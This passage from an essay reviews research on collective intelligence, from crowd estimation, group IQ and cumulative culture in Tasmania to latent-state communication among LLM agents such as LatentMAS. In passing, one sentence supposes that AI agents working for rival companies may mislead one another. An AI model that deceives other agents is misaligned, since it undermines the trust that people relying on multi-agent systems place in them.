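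*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes Lorenz's result as surprising, because Rowe and colleagues had earlier found that feedback improved accuracy, whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. A reanalysis by Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, helps explain the conflict. Using data on 2,885 people from four experiments, they found that the effect of influence depends on how the first guesses are distributed and on whether a few people have most of the influence.

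Hearing the reasons for an estimate also differs from learning only the number. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone had twenty seconds to write down each guess. Groups of five then discussed half of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all the questions again alone.

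The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first guesses. The group answers also took less of people's time, about 27 minutes per question in total, compared with 467 for the individual guesses. But a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first guesses, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten first guesses.

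The way discussion changed the guesses explains this odd pattern. Members of a group moved towards one another, as in Lorenz's experiment, but the answers they agreed on were less biased than their averages, meaning they erred less in a consistent direction. The answers of different groups also moved further apart. A single group's answer therefore contained less shared error but more random error, and averaging over several groups removes only the random error. Adding more separate individuals can't reduce the shared error, just as extra copies of the surveyor could not.

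Navajas and colleagues tried seven simple rules for combining the first guesses, such as taking the median or giving more weight to confident people, and none was as accurate as the groups. In a second experiment with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. On questions that nobody discussed, a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 per cent. But that attempt lasted only twenty seconds, so the comparison doesn't show what a full minute of thinking alone would have achieved. The evidence that discussion reduced bias was fairly weak (p = 0.03).

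### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues reported that groups have one too. They gave varied tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five and found that a group's results on some tasks predicted its results on others. This "collective intelligence factor" was only weakly related to the average intelligence of the group's members or to the intelligence of its smartest member. It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, in groups that shared the talking more equally, and in groups with more women.

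If that is right, how a group works together matters more than who is in it. Two papers challenged the claim in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data and concluded that a general factor explained too little of the differences in performance on most tasks. They argued that statistical artefacts, such as a few groups making little effort on any task, could make one seem to exist. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from equal turn-taking or from having more women in a group.

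Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way members collaborated predicted it better than their individual skill did. Their sample is much larger than Bates and Gupta's, which makes the factor hard to dismiss altogether, but how much it owes to individual ability is still disputed. Even a well-established factor would only show that some groups are consistently better than others. To show that interaction makes a group better than its members working apart, researchers would still need to compare interacting groups with nominal ones.

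### Kasparov against the World

Most of these experiments put strangers together for an hour or less. The 1999 chess game that Yudkowsky used in his debate with Hanson lasted four months, so its players had time to organise. Microsoft hosted it online and allowed about a day for each move. Four young players recommended moves to the voters and explained why. Anyone could discuss the position on a public forum. One of the four, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, gathered the forum's analysis into a single growing tree of possible continuations. For about forty moves, the voters almost always chose her recommendation.

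Unlike a vote alone, the tree let a player who found a flaw in a line of play add the refutation, so nobody else had to analyse that line again. Chess suits this kind of work because anyone who doubts a refutation can play through the moves, which allows a weak player to correct a strong one. Kasparov said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game.

It is harder to say whether the World played better than its best member could have, as Yudkowsky believes it did. Grandmasters from a chess school in St Petersburg contributed analysis, many participants used chess programs, and nobody tested how Krush or the grandmasters would have done alone with a day for each move. Anatoly Karpov had beaten an online crowd in 32 moves in 1996, but that game was much faster and the voters had no comparable organisation. Comparing the two games therefore doesn't show how much the forum helped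 and how much the extra time did.

The World's organisation also failed late in the game. On move 58 Krush's recommendation did not reach the voters in time, and they chose a move she had not favoured. Kasparov won four moves later, though the World's position may already have been lost by move 58. He did not have to wait for anyone's messages before choosing his moves.

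## Knowledge that builds up across a population

The people who voted on moves against Kasparov began the game knowing openings and endgames that other players had worked out over centuries. No voter could have discovered all of this alone, and the same is true of most things people know how to do. Some researchers conclude that human ability belongs largely to populations rather than to individuals.

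Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that nobody alive could recreate their own world in one lifetime. They also point to explorers who failed to survive in unfamiliar places because they lacked the know-how that local people had built up over generations. Even in a small society, no one knows everything. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, use 32 medicinal plants, but according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, no individual in one study knew all of them.

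Muthukrishna and Henrich use "collective brain" to mean a society whose members learn selectively from one another, and so produce and preserve inventions that nobody designed as a whole. They think most new ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of older ideas. For example, at least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, had both read Thomas Malthus and the same popular book on natural history. The Darwin and Wallace example also helps the sceptic about interaction, because each man made the discovery on his own after reading what others had written.

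In their account, the rate of innovation depends on three things:

- Sociality, which means how many people there are and how well connected they are.
- Transmission fidelity, which means how accurately people copy what others know.
- Transmission variance, which means how much the results of copying differ from one learner to the next.

Spreading good ideas can get in the way of finding new ones. If everyone can see what the most successful person is doing, good ideas spread quickly, but people also stop trying anything else.

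### How a population gains or loses a skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) had already put these three quantities into a mathematical model. Suppose N people in each generation learn to make fishing nets by trying to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Copying is difficult, so the typical learner ends up worse than the teacher by an amount α. But learners make different mistakes and try different things, and a few end up better than the teacher. The quantity β measures how widely their results vary.

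With the probability distribution that Henrich chose, the best of N learners is on average better than the typical learner by β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The next generation copies this best learner, so from one generation to the next the average skill changes by

Δz = β(0.577 + ln N) − α

Skill therefore builds up only if the best learner's lead is larger than the usual loss in copying, which requires

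N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is 8 and β is 1, the population needs about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners, the average skill rises by 0.87 each generation, and with 1,000 it falls by 0.52. For an easier skill with α at 6, about 230 learners are enough, so the skill improves in either population. A shrinking society could therefore lose its most difficult techniques while still improving its simple ones. The model also implies that a larger β helps, because people copy the lucky mistakes and ignore the rest.

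Within one generation, the learners resemble parallel copies that vary at random. In the example with α at 8, each learner has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of surpassing the teacher. The chance that at least one does, or pass@n, is 28 per cent for 1,000 learners and 74 per cent for 4,000. Parallel copies would stop there, but the next generation of net-makers starts from the best result. If learners couldn't choose whom to copy, N would in effect be 1, and skill would fall by 7.4 in each generation however many people there were.

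### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain a puzzle about Tasmania. People reached it from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when land connected the two. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut them off. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

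The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians had lost some of their technology. At one site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago. After that, bone tools disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, and early European visitors reported that the Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Meanwhile, their stone tools improved slightly.

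Henrich argues that isolation reduced the number of people from whom a Tasmanian could learn. He starts with an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, excludes children and assumes that only one sex practised a given skill, which leaves about 1,000 learners. He compares the Tasmanians with the hunter-gatherers of Tierra del Fuego to answer the suggestion that Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools in their climate. The Fuegians lived in a colder place and hunted similar animals, and they used nets, barbed spears and bows. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

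Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are all harder to make. Henrich mentions the possibility that Tasmanians never fished, and that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. He replies that it would be just as puzzling if they had never learned to fish, but in that case the absence of fishing would not be evidence of a loss.

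The model has problems too. Vaesen and colleagues report simulations in which population size has no effect on skill if people copy only their parents or do whatever is most common. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had found that the required population stayed the same if some people copied their parents and the rest copied the most skilled person. But his formula implies that people who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they lost as much as other learners, the population would have to be larger, because few of them would surpass the best net-maker.

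The anthropologist Dwight Read asked in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* whether the Tasmanians' technology was adequate for their needs. In 2012 Read concluded that neither the Tasmanian evidence nor data on fishing tools from Oceania supports the model. In *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, Read and Andersson add that the model works only if some people reach implausibly high levels of skill.

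Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, such as the risk of failing to find food. Only two found that population size mattered, and neither accounted for larger societies having more specialists. So the evidence that population size explains the technology of early societies is weak, and Tasmania is a poor example to support that explanation. The broader claim that nobody could reinvent what a society knows doesn't depend on the explanation or on Tasmania.

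### Building up knowledge in the laboratory

Experimenters can control who learns from whom. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues with 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a demonstration of how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game over 15 rounds. The net was the harder task. By the end, nobody was making it in eight of the pairs, five of the groups of four, two of the groups of eight and one of the groups of sixteen.

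Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated that a person acting alone would make only the arrowhead 80 per cent of the time. If members acted independently, nobody would make the net in 64 per cent of pairs, but this would happen in only 3 per cent of groups of sixteen. The results fit this pattern. The larger groups kept the net because they had more chances to include someone who could make it, as pass@n predicts, so the experiment gives little evidence that members helped one another.

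A later experiment does give such evidence. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) gave students 45 minutes to build a virtual totem pole. They combined six basic materials into tools, and those tools into better ones, and needed at least eight inventions before they could cut a log. Some played alone, while others played in groups of six and could see what the other members had invented and how. Of the students who played alone, 18 per cent built a totem pole, compared with 87 per cent of those in groups. The average score of players in groups was eight times as high.

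The best of the 60 isolated players scored 1,250, and 70 per cent of the players in groups scored at least as much. If one person in sixty can reach that score alone, about 10 per cent of sets of six isolated players would include someone who did. Even if the true rate were five times higher, only 41 per cent would. At least 70 per cent of the real groups must have included such a player, so the groups pass the strict test of interaction with the same playing time per person. Accurate copying was essential, since none of the players who could see other people's inventions but not the recipes beat the best isolated player.

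### Groups that stay partly separate

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested whether it is best for everyone to learn from everyone. They put 144 students in groups of six and gave each player 72 attempts to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients. Two of the 56 possible mixtures yielded a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 led to A2 and then A3, and B1 led to B2 and then B3. A player needed both A3 and B3 to get further.

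In the fully connected groups, all six players saw one another's results after every attempt. The partly connected groups were split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts. After that, individual players made short visits to other pairs.

| Share of the 12 groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
| B3 | 33% | 67% |
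| Both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. But a player with A2 would lose points by going back to look for B1, and players usually adopted a successful ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. So whole groups settled on one path, and on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 attempts. Separate pairs often took different paths by chance, and every group that found both A3 and B3 later combined them. Developers of some AI research systems also keep groups of agents apart and then merge them.

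Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress required both paths, and they made copying easy. Outside the laboratory, a small isolated group might lose what it knew before anyone visited. This fits a later model, *Divide and conquer* by Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in which an intermediate degree of separation between groups is best.

Having more people to learn from can also hinder improvement. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 people make paper planes. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres when each person studied one earlier plane, but hardly rose when each had to study two or four. Those who saw more planes copied them less accurately, perhaps because they could not keep them all in mind. People who made eight planes in a row alone improved by 1.38 metres, about as much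 as a chain of eight people who each made one. Fay and colleagues urge caution about this comparison because the people working alone had more practice.

### Why other apes have no collective brain

Chimpanzees and gorillas also live in groups and learn from one another. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group that combined different members' attempts into a new technique, which others then copied. Yet chimpanzees use only six of the BaYaka's 32 medicinal plants and gorillas use nine, and no ape society has built up anything like human technology. If living in groups were enough, we would expect some ape societies to have done so. It seems that individual minds able to use culture had to come first, which supports Yudkowsky's side in his argument with Hanson about chimpanzees.

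Muthukrishna and Henrich accept part of this. In their simulations, culture is more likely to start accumulating if a species' ancestors were good at learning alone, because otherwise nobody knows anything worth copying. The copying must also be very accurate. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated species that began with widespread social learning started accumulating culture when copying was more than about 85 per cent accurate, while those that began by learning mostly alone needed nearly perfect accuracy.

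The totem-pole experiment supports the same conclusion. Derex and Boyd also had simple computer programs play the game by combining items at random. Groups of six programs averaged 99 points, while isolated humans averaged 181. Seeing others' inventions roughly doubled the programs' scores but multiplied the humans' by eight. This shows that a group gains far more from sharing when its members can reason about what they see, though it is weak evidence about apes, which are much more capable than these programs.

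The claim that the necessary abilities came entirely before culture is harder to defend. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that brains and culture grew together, since cooking and better hunting tools supplied the energy for larger brains, which could store more know-how. Individual ability also doesn't explain why technology became much more complex only long after anatomically modern humans appeared. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that early humans probably had roughly our potential to learn, and that the step from chimpanzees to modern people owes as much to cultural evolution as to biology. This is a good argument against crediting the whole difference to better brains. But the argument from apes also weakens the claim by Evans and colleagues that earlier leaps in intelligence were social rather than individual, because at least one of those leaps seems to have needed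 both.

### One immortal mind with perfect notes

A society's accumulated knowledge easily satisfies reading (a) of "qualitatively new", since no member could produce it in a lifetime. The groups in the totem-pole experiment also satisfied (b), the strict test. Reading (c) is harder to satisfy, because a single mind with unlimited time might build up the same knowledge.

In Henrich's model, a population has to be large mainly to make up for what each generation loses in copying. Suppose one person never dies, thinks very fast and keeps perfect notes. She never has to copy anyone, so her copying loss, α, is zero. She can keep every improvement and discard every failure, so her skill rises even though the population size, N, is 1. A population of 4,000 Tasmanians accumulates 40 million person-years of experience over 10,000 years. At a million times normal speed, she would accumulate as much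 in 40 years.

This assumes that she was capable enough to begin with and can find the right note when she needs it. The fully connected groups settled on one approach too early, and she would have to avoid doing the same. She could, as Grace suggests, put aside her notes on A and start again with B, but she would have to decide to do this while A was still giving better results, whereas the separate pairs took different paths without anyone planning it.

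The immortal would find it harder to make up for working in only one place at a time. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove, and Alexander Fleming found penicillin after mould drifted in through an open window. Both men knew enough to recognise what had happened, as the immortal would, but a million people in a million places have more such accidents than one person at a desk. The immortal could eventually visit all those places and repeat every experiment, but each canoe she built would take as long to test as anyone else's.

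## The comparison of a society with a brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich use "collective brain" to describe how a society learns. Some writers extend the comparison into an argument. A single neuron understands nothing and only fires or stays silent in response to signals from other neurons, yet tens of billions of connected neurons can prove theorems. If connecting neurons makes that much difference, connecting people or AI systems might produce a mind as far above a person as a person is above a neuron. Such a mind would meet even reading (c) of "qualitatively new", because a lone neuron would never prove a theorem however long it worked.

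A brain does have abilities that none of its neurons has, but this doesn't show that connections are enough to produce such abilities. A liver also consists of billions of cells that exchange signals, and it can't think. So the argument depends on whether the links between people resemble those between neurons in the respects that allow a brain to think.

### Minds built from simpler parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind is a kind of society, made up of many small processes that are each mindless by themselves. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one process finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it in place. It doesn't follow from Minsky's argument that every society is a kind of mind.

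The Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* cites Minsky in support of that further step. The philosopher David Chalmers had dismissed brain emulation as a route to superintelligence because it would yield only a human brain's worth of intelligence. The post replies that human societies already prove superintelligence is possible. Its example is a box of a thousand emulated brains that run as fast as the hardware allows, communicate, raise children and try out different forms of organisation. The box might well be superintelligent, but the example combines many minds, interaction and speed-up, so it can't show which of them would be responsible.

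Douglas Hofstadter's ant colony is closer to a society, because ants are separate animals. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), an anteater converses with a colony called Aunt Hillary, although none of her ants understands a word. The same ants had formed a colony with a different personality before a storm scattered them and they reorganised. Aunt Hillary is fictional, but real colonies can find short routes to food without any ant comparing the routes. Ants on the shorter route return sooner, so scent builds up there faster and attracts more ants. The colony therefore has an ability that no ant has, though it is far more limited than conversation.

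The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of major transitions in evolution in which separate units became parts of a bigger one, as when single cells gave rise to animals. After such a transition, units that once reproduced independently can reproduce only as part of the whole.

Evans and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) extend this series through human history to AI. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language then let knowledge build up across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that could coordinate over longer periods than any of their members. Language models learn from the written results of all this. They expect the next step to be a society of eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem might start a small society of its own copies, and one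 of those copies might start another. Each society would dissolve once it had solved its part.

The primate example fits badly with Evans and colleagues' claim that these leaps were social rather than individual. They cite Robin Dunbar's work, which links larger groups to a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. If Dunbar is right, group life led to better individual brains. Writing and law are better examples, since a scribe's brain was much like those of his illiterate ancestors. Evans and colleagues also claim less than the analogy with neurons would suggest, since they expect intelligence to grow like a city and reject the idea of "a single meta-mind".

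The essay *The other superintelligence* goes further and concludes that human collectives are superintelligent agents, because no reasonable definition of an intelligent agent would exclude them. Countries pursue goals that no citizen fully knows, and no individual can stop them. But being hard to stop is evidence of power as much as of intelligence, because unintelligent things such as glaciers are also hard to stop.

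### How much the links can carry

The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, according to *Intrinsic organization of the corpus callosum*. Two people usually communicate by speech. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that all convey about 39 bits a second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries between 5 bits (a choice among 32 equally likely syllables) and 8 bits (a choice among 256). People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so multiplying the bits per syllable by the syllables per second gives nearly the same rate for every language.

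We can use the senses as a rough guide to how much each fibre of the corpus callosum carries. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports estimates of about 10 million bits a second for the million cells that connect the eye to the brain, or 10 bits each, and about 0.3 bits a second for a fibre from the ear. At 0.3 bits per fibre, the corpus callosum would carry 60 million bits a second, and two people would have to talk for almost 18 days to exchange what the halves of the brain exchange in one second. At 10 bits per fibre, they would have to talk for more than a year and a half.

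This calculation assumes that callosal fibres carry as much information as sensory ones and that each carries something different. It also counts traffic in both directions. Neighbouring fibres probably repeat much of one another's signal, but even if only one in a thousand carried anything new, the link would still carry information at least 1,500 times as fast as speech.

The gap is much smaller between particular regions. In *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, Rosen and Halgren (2022) calculated that two areas of the cortex typically share about 6,200 fibres if they are in the same half of the brain, and about 1,300 if they are in opposite halves.

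| Link | Fibres | Capacity relative to speech, at 0.3 bits per fibre | At 10 bits per fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus callosum | 200 million | 1.5 million times | 51 million times |
| Two areas in the same half | 6,200 | 48 times | 1,600 times |
| Two areas in opposite halves | 1,300 | 10 times | 330 times |

On the lowest estimate, then, the link between two areas in opposite halves of the brain carries only ten times as much information per second as a conversation. The brain's advantage comes largely from having a great many such links working at once.

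People may also be unable to use a much faster link between their brains. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimate that people make choices at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, perceiving or remembering. In typing, for example, the estimate counts which key someone presses but not how hard. The figure is contested, but if it is roughly right, a cable between two people's brains might not let them exchange ideas much faster than a phone call does. Jiang adds that a few words can convey a lot between people who share a history and a situation. For example, two accountants who have worked together for years may settle a whole tax return with "same as last time".

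Shared context doesn't help when neither person knows what to mention. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine an economist and a physicist whose fields are connected in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. They could find the connection by explaining their work to each other at length, but first they would have to suspect that this was worth doing. If their brains were parts of one brain, the connection might simply occur to them. Sotala and Valpola think this would take at least millions of links between the two brains. Their example is the best reason to think bandwidth matters, because it concerns questions nobody would think to ask.

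### What happens when surgeons cut the link

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy, so researchers can test what a brain does without it. The left half of the brain sees the right side of the visual field and usually controls speech. If an experimenter shows "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, a split-brain patient says "dog", but may draw a fire with the left hand. The patient never reports a hot dog, although each half has understood its own word.

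Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients whose corpus callosum was fully cut and a fourth who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a spot on a patient's hand and asked the patient to indicate the same spot on that hand or the other. The three patients with a full cut were right 36 times out of 38 on the same hand, but only 7 times out of 41 across hands. Bekir and colleagues expected the fourth man to pass only the visual tests, because his remaining fibres mainly connect visual areas. He passed every kind of test and was right in all ten trials of touch across hands.

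They suggest that his brain had reorganised in the six years since the operation, or that he had kept just enough fibres to stay above a threshold. Some patients with similar operations had trouble when researchers tested them within six months. Either way, the benefit of the connection isn't proportional to its width. But the tests were simple. Picking one of five fingers takes little more than two bits of information, so the man might have lost a richer kind of exchange that nobody tested.

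It also follows that the other three patients failed at tasks that speech could have handled easily. They seem to have lost an automatic route between the halves, since some patients can learn to use a slower one. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient whose right half saw a digit. His left half guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until the guess was right. This looks like two people playing a guessing game, though he may have known the digit and had trouble saying it.

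In everyday life, split-brain patients behave fairly normally and report feeling unchanged. This counts against the analogy, because the halves of a brain are much more like two people than two neurons are. Restoring the 200 million fibres between them would bring back some important abilities, but it wouldn't make the patients vastly more capable than they are now. The evidence isn't decisive, because the halves developed together and still share connections deeper in the brain. Researchers disagree about whether such patients have one consciousness or two, but that is a separate question from what the patients can do, and the same is true of a society.

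### Who adjusts the connections

A brain changes its connections as it learns, strengthening some and weakening others, and no neuron has to agree. Artificial neural networks do this more exactly, because the training program calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts that connection slightly. In a company, people choose whom to consult and what to tell them. If a product fails, managers can rarely work out which of ten thousand conversations went wrong. Markets come somewhat closer to learning in this way, because customers stop buying from suppliers who let them down, but losing a customer doesn't show the supplier which decision to change.

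Neurons also have nothing to gain by doing less work. The cells of a body come from one fertilised egg, and almost all of them die with it. When some cells multiply at the expense of the rest, the result can be cancer. People have interests of their own, and Sotala and Valpola point out that each member of a large group is tempted to contribute less and rely on the others. Members may also hide what they know.

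Evans and colleagues answer that good institutions don't need virtuous members. A court works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills the roles. Evans and colleagues also regard conflict as a resource, which fits Mercier and Sperber's finding that people look harder for flaws in arguments they oppose. Rival interests can help a society find mistakes, but they also force it to spend effort on courts, contracts and audits that a brain doesn't need.

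### When the parts can already think

The greatest difference may be that a neuron can do almost none of what a brain does, while a person can do a little of nearly everything a society does. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, runs to more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors. It is far too long for most mathematicians to master, but somebody understood each step, whereas a neuron understands no step in a person's thinking. The proof suggests that a society can think about far more at once than its members can, but gives no sign of a similar gap in the kind of thing they can understand.

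*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* quotes an exchange in which Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute for research on AI risk, made a related point. He said that organisations have human limits because they consist of humans, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post objects that organisations own warehouses full of computers too. That is true, but then at least part of the extra ability comes from the computers.

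A society also benefits from having intelligent parts. In Derex and Boyd's totem-pole experiment, seeing other players' inventions helped people far more than it helped programs that combined items at random. We might therefore expect a smaller gain in ability from person to society than from neuron to brain, but more benefit from each message.

### Slow organisations and collective stupidity

Organisations also think slowly. A brain can perform about a hundred sequential steps in a second. If each step in a company takes a day, because someone has to read a message and reply, the same hundred steps take more than three months. Adding staff doesn't shorten this sequence and may lengthen it, since twenty people form 190 pairs who might need to keep each other informed, and two hundred people form 19,900. A hierarchy avoids most of this communication. If every manager has ten subordinates,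 six levels of management are enough for a million workers, but some information is lost in the handoff at each level.

Commenters on the post about organisations disagreed over whether such drawbacks must eventually outweigh the benefits of growth. One cited the physicist Geoffrey West, who found that cities become more productive per person as they grow, while companies do not. Another replied that a city depends on food and roads from outside, and that the advantage might vanish if the calculation included them. A third observed that diminishing returns don't imply an end to growth, since each extra scientist may discover less than the last while science keeps advancing.

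The network scientist Petter Holme raised a broader objection to Evans and colleagues in a March 2026 blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He accepts that people together can solve problems that no individual could, but thinks that groups also have ways of becoming stupider, citing public debate about AI and the falling returns to academic research. He suggests that collective intelligence may have exceeded collective stupidity for long enough to produce the knowledge that AI systems learn from, and that the two may now cancel out. In that case, societies of agents would run into the same "wall of stupidity" as people.

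Holme offers this only as a possibility, and he gives no reason why the two forces should balance now. Falling returns are also weak evidence of stupidity, because they could mean that scientists made the easier discoveries first. But he is right that groups can do worse than their members. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups with all the facts between them usually chose the wrong candidate. The stronger part of his objection is that we should stop arguing from analogies with human society, including his own. AI agents started out as imitations of people, but developers may soon have reasons to build them quite differently.

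### AI agents that share their internal states

Several differences between brains and societies are smaller when the society consists of AI agents. Copies of one model share the same training and don't compete for promotion, although agents that work for rival companies may still have reasons to mislead one another. Agents can reply in seconds rather than days. Developers can also train agents together, so that a program adjusts how they communicate, much as learning adjusts a brain's connections. This doesn't guarantee that they will communicate, because Lowe and colleagues showed that a trained agent's messages can reflect what it knows even if the receiver ignores them (cited in Zhang and Emu, 2026, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*).

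Agents can also communicate without words. A language model represents what it has read as long lists of numbers, called internal states. When it writes, it reduces the latest list to a single token and discards the rest. It also keeps a cache of numbers for every token so far, which it uses as it continues. *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains that a second agent that receives this cache can carry on as if it had read everything the first one read.

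*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system built on this principle. In one version, four copies of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each copy reasons by feeding its latest internal state back into itself for up to 80 steps, then passes its cache to the next, and only the solver writes text.

Zou and colleagues calculate that one internal state of the model Qwen3-8B could hold as much as 377 tokens. We get the same figure if each of the 4,096 numbers in the state can independently take three values, because 377 tokens from a vocabulary of about 152,000 offer roughly 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ possibilities. This is an upper limit on what a state could hold and doesn't show how much the receiver uses. In tests on nine sets of questions, LatentMAS was up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than the alternatives, wrote 71 to 84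 per cent fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast. On average it was only 2.8 per cent more accurate than a similar chain of agents that wrote to one another, so most of the benefit was in using fewer tokens and running faster.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested whether the receiver uses what the sender passes on. It replaced the cache for each question with one from a different question. If the content matters, accuracy should fall.

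They first gave the sender four made-up names, each with a made-up signal word, and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. It was right about a quarter of the time, the rate expected from guessing, when the cache came from a list that didn't contain the answer. The agents had clearly communicated, but the receiver also got everything right when it read the list as text, so this task needed very little bandwidth.

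Results were quite different on standard test questions, which both agents could read. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B answered 93.7 per cent correctly whether the cache came from the same question or a different one. On medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have benefited from having a normal-looking cache, whatever question it came from. These results agree with the proofs by Ao and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, since an agent that has read the same question has no new facts to pass on.

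Zhang and Emu found that the content of messages helped more on harder problems. With the smaller model Qwen3-4B, LatentMAS gained 15 points on a set of competition mathematics questions. A message about a different problem still produced 8.3 of those points, and the other 6.7 depended on getting the right message. With Qwen3-8B, most of the gain remained when the message was about something else. So the content of another agent's thinking can help even when both agents have the same facts, but looking only at accuracy greatly overstates how much it helps.

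Wider links don't reliably help either. Zhang and Emu cite experiments in which compressed caches matched or outperformed full ones, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) presents a system that sends only one layer of the cache. This is less surprising if most test questions hardly depend on the content sent. When the receiver needed the sender's facts, Cheng and colleagues found that KVComm, which sends about a third of the layers, transferred only about a tenth as much as LatentMAS.

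Close links also make the agents less like a society. If the second agent continues from the first one's complete cache, the two resemble one mind that changes role halfway through. Sotala and Valpola similarly expect that joining two brains directly would produce one mind with a single focus of attention. A sceptic about interaction could then accept the whole analogy, since following it would produce a larger individual mind. A shared cache would also bring back the long context that made Anchan and Sen's single agent fail on the ledgers.

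Agents that run different models have the most to teach one another, but they are also the hardest to connect. *Agent Primitives* (2026) limits its cache-sharing experiments to agents that run the same model, because a different model's internal numbers don't mean the same thing. A system called C2C uses a trained translator to get around this. Cheng and colleagues tested it by linking an older Qwen model to a newer one and giving only the older model the list of names. The newer model did no better when the older one had the right list than when it had a wrong one.

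## AI groups tested against independent agents at equal cost

Most groups of AI agents exchange ordinary text rather than caches. The best-known method is debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again, often for two or three rounds before a final vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) found that debate beat a single model on six tests of reasoning and factual accuracy. But the debating agents wrote several answers for every one that the single model wrote, so the comparison couldn't show whether reading one another's arguments helped or whether more attempts alone would have done as well.

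### Debate against voting

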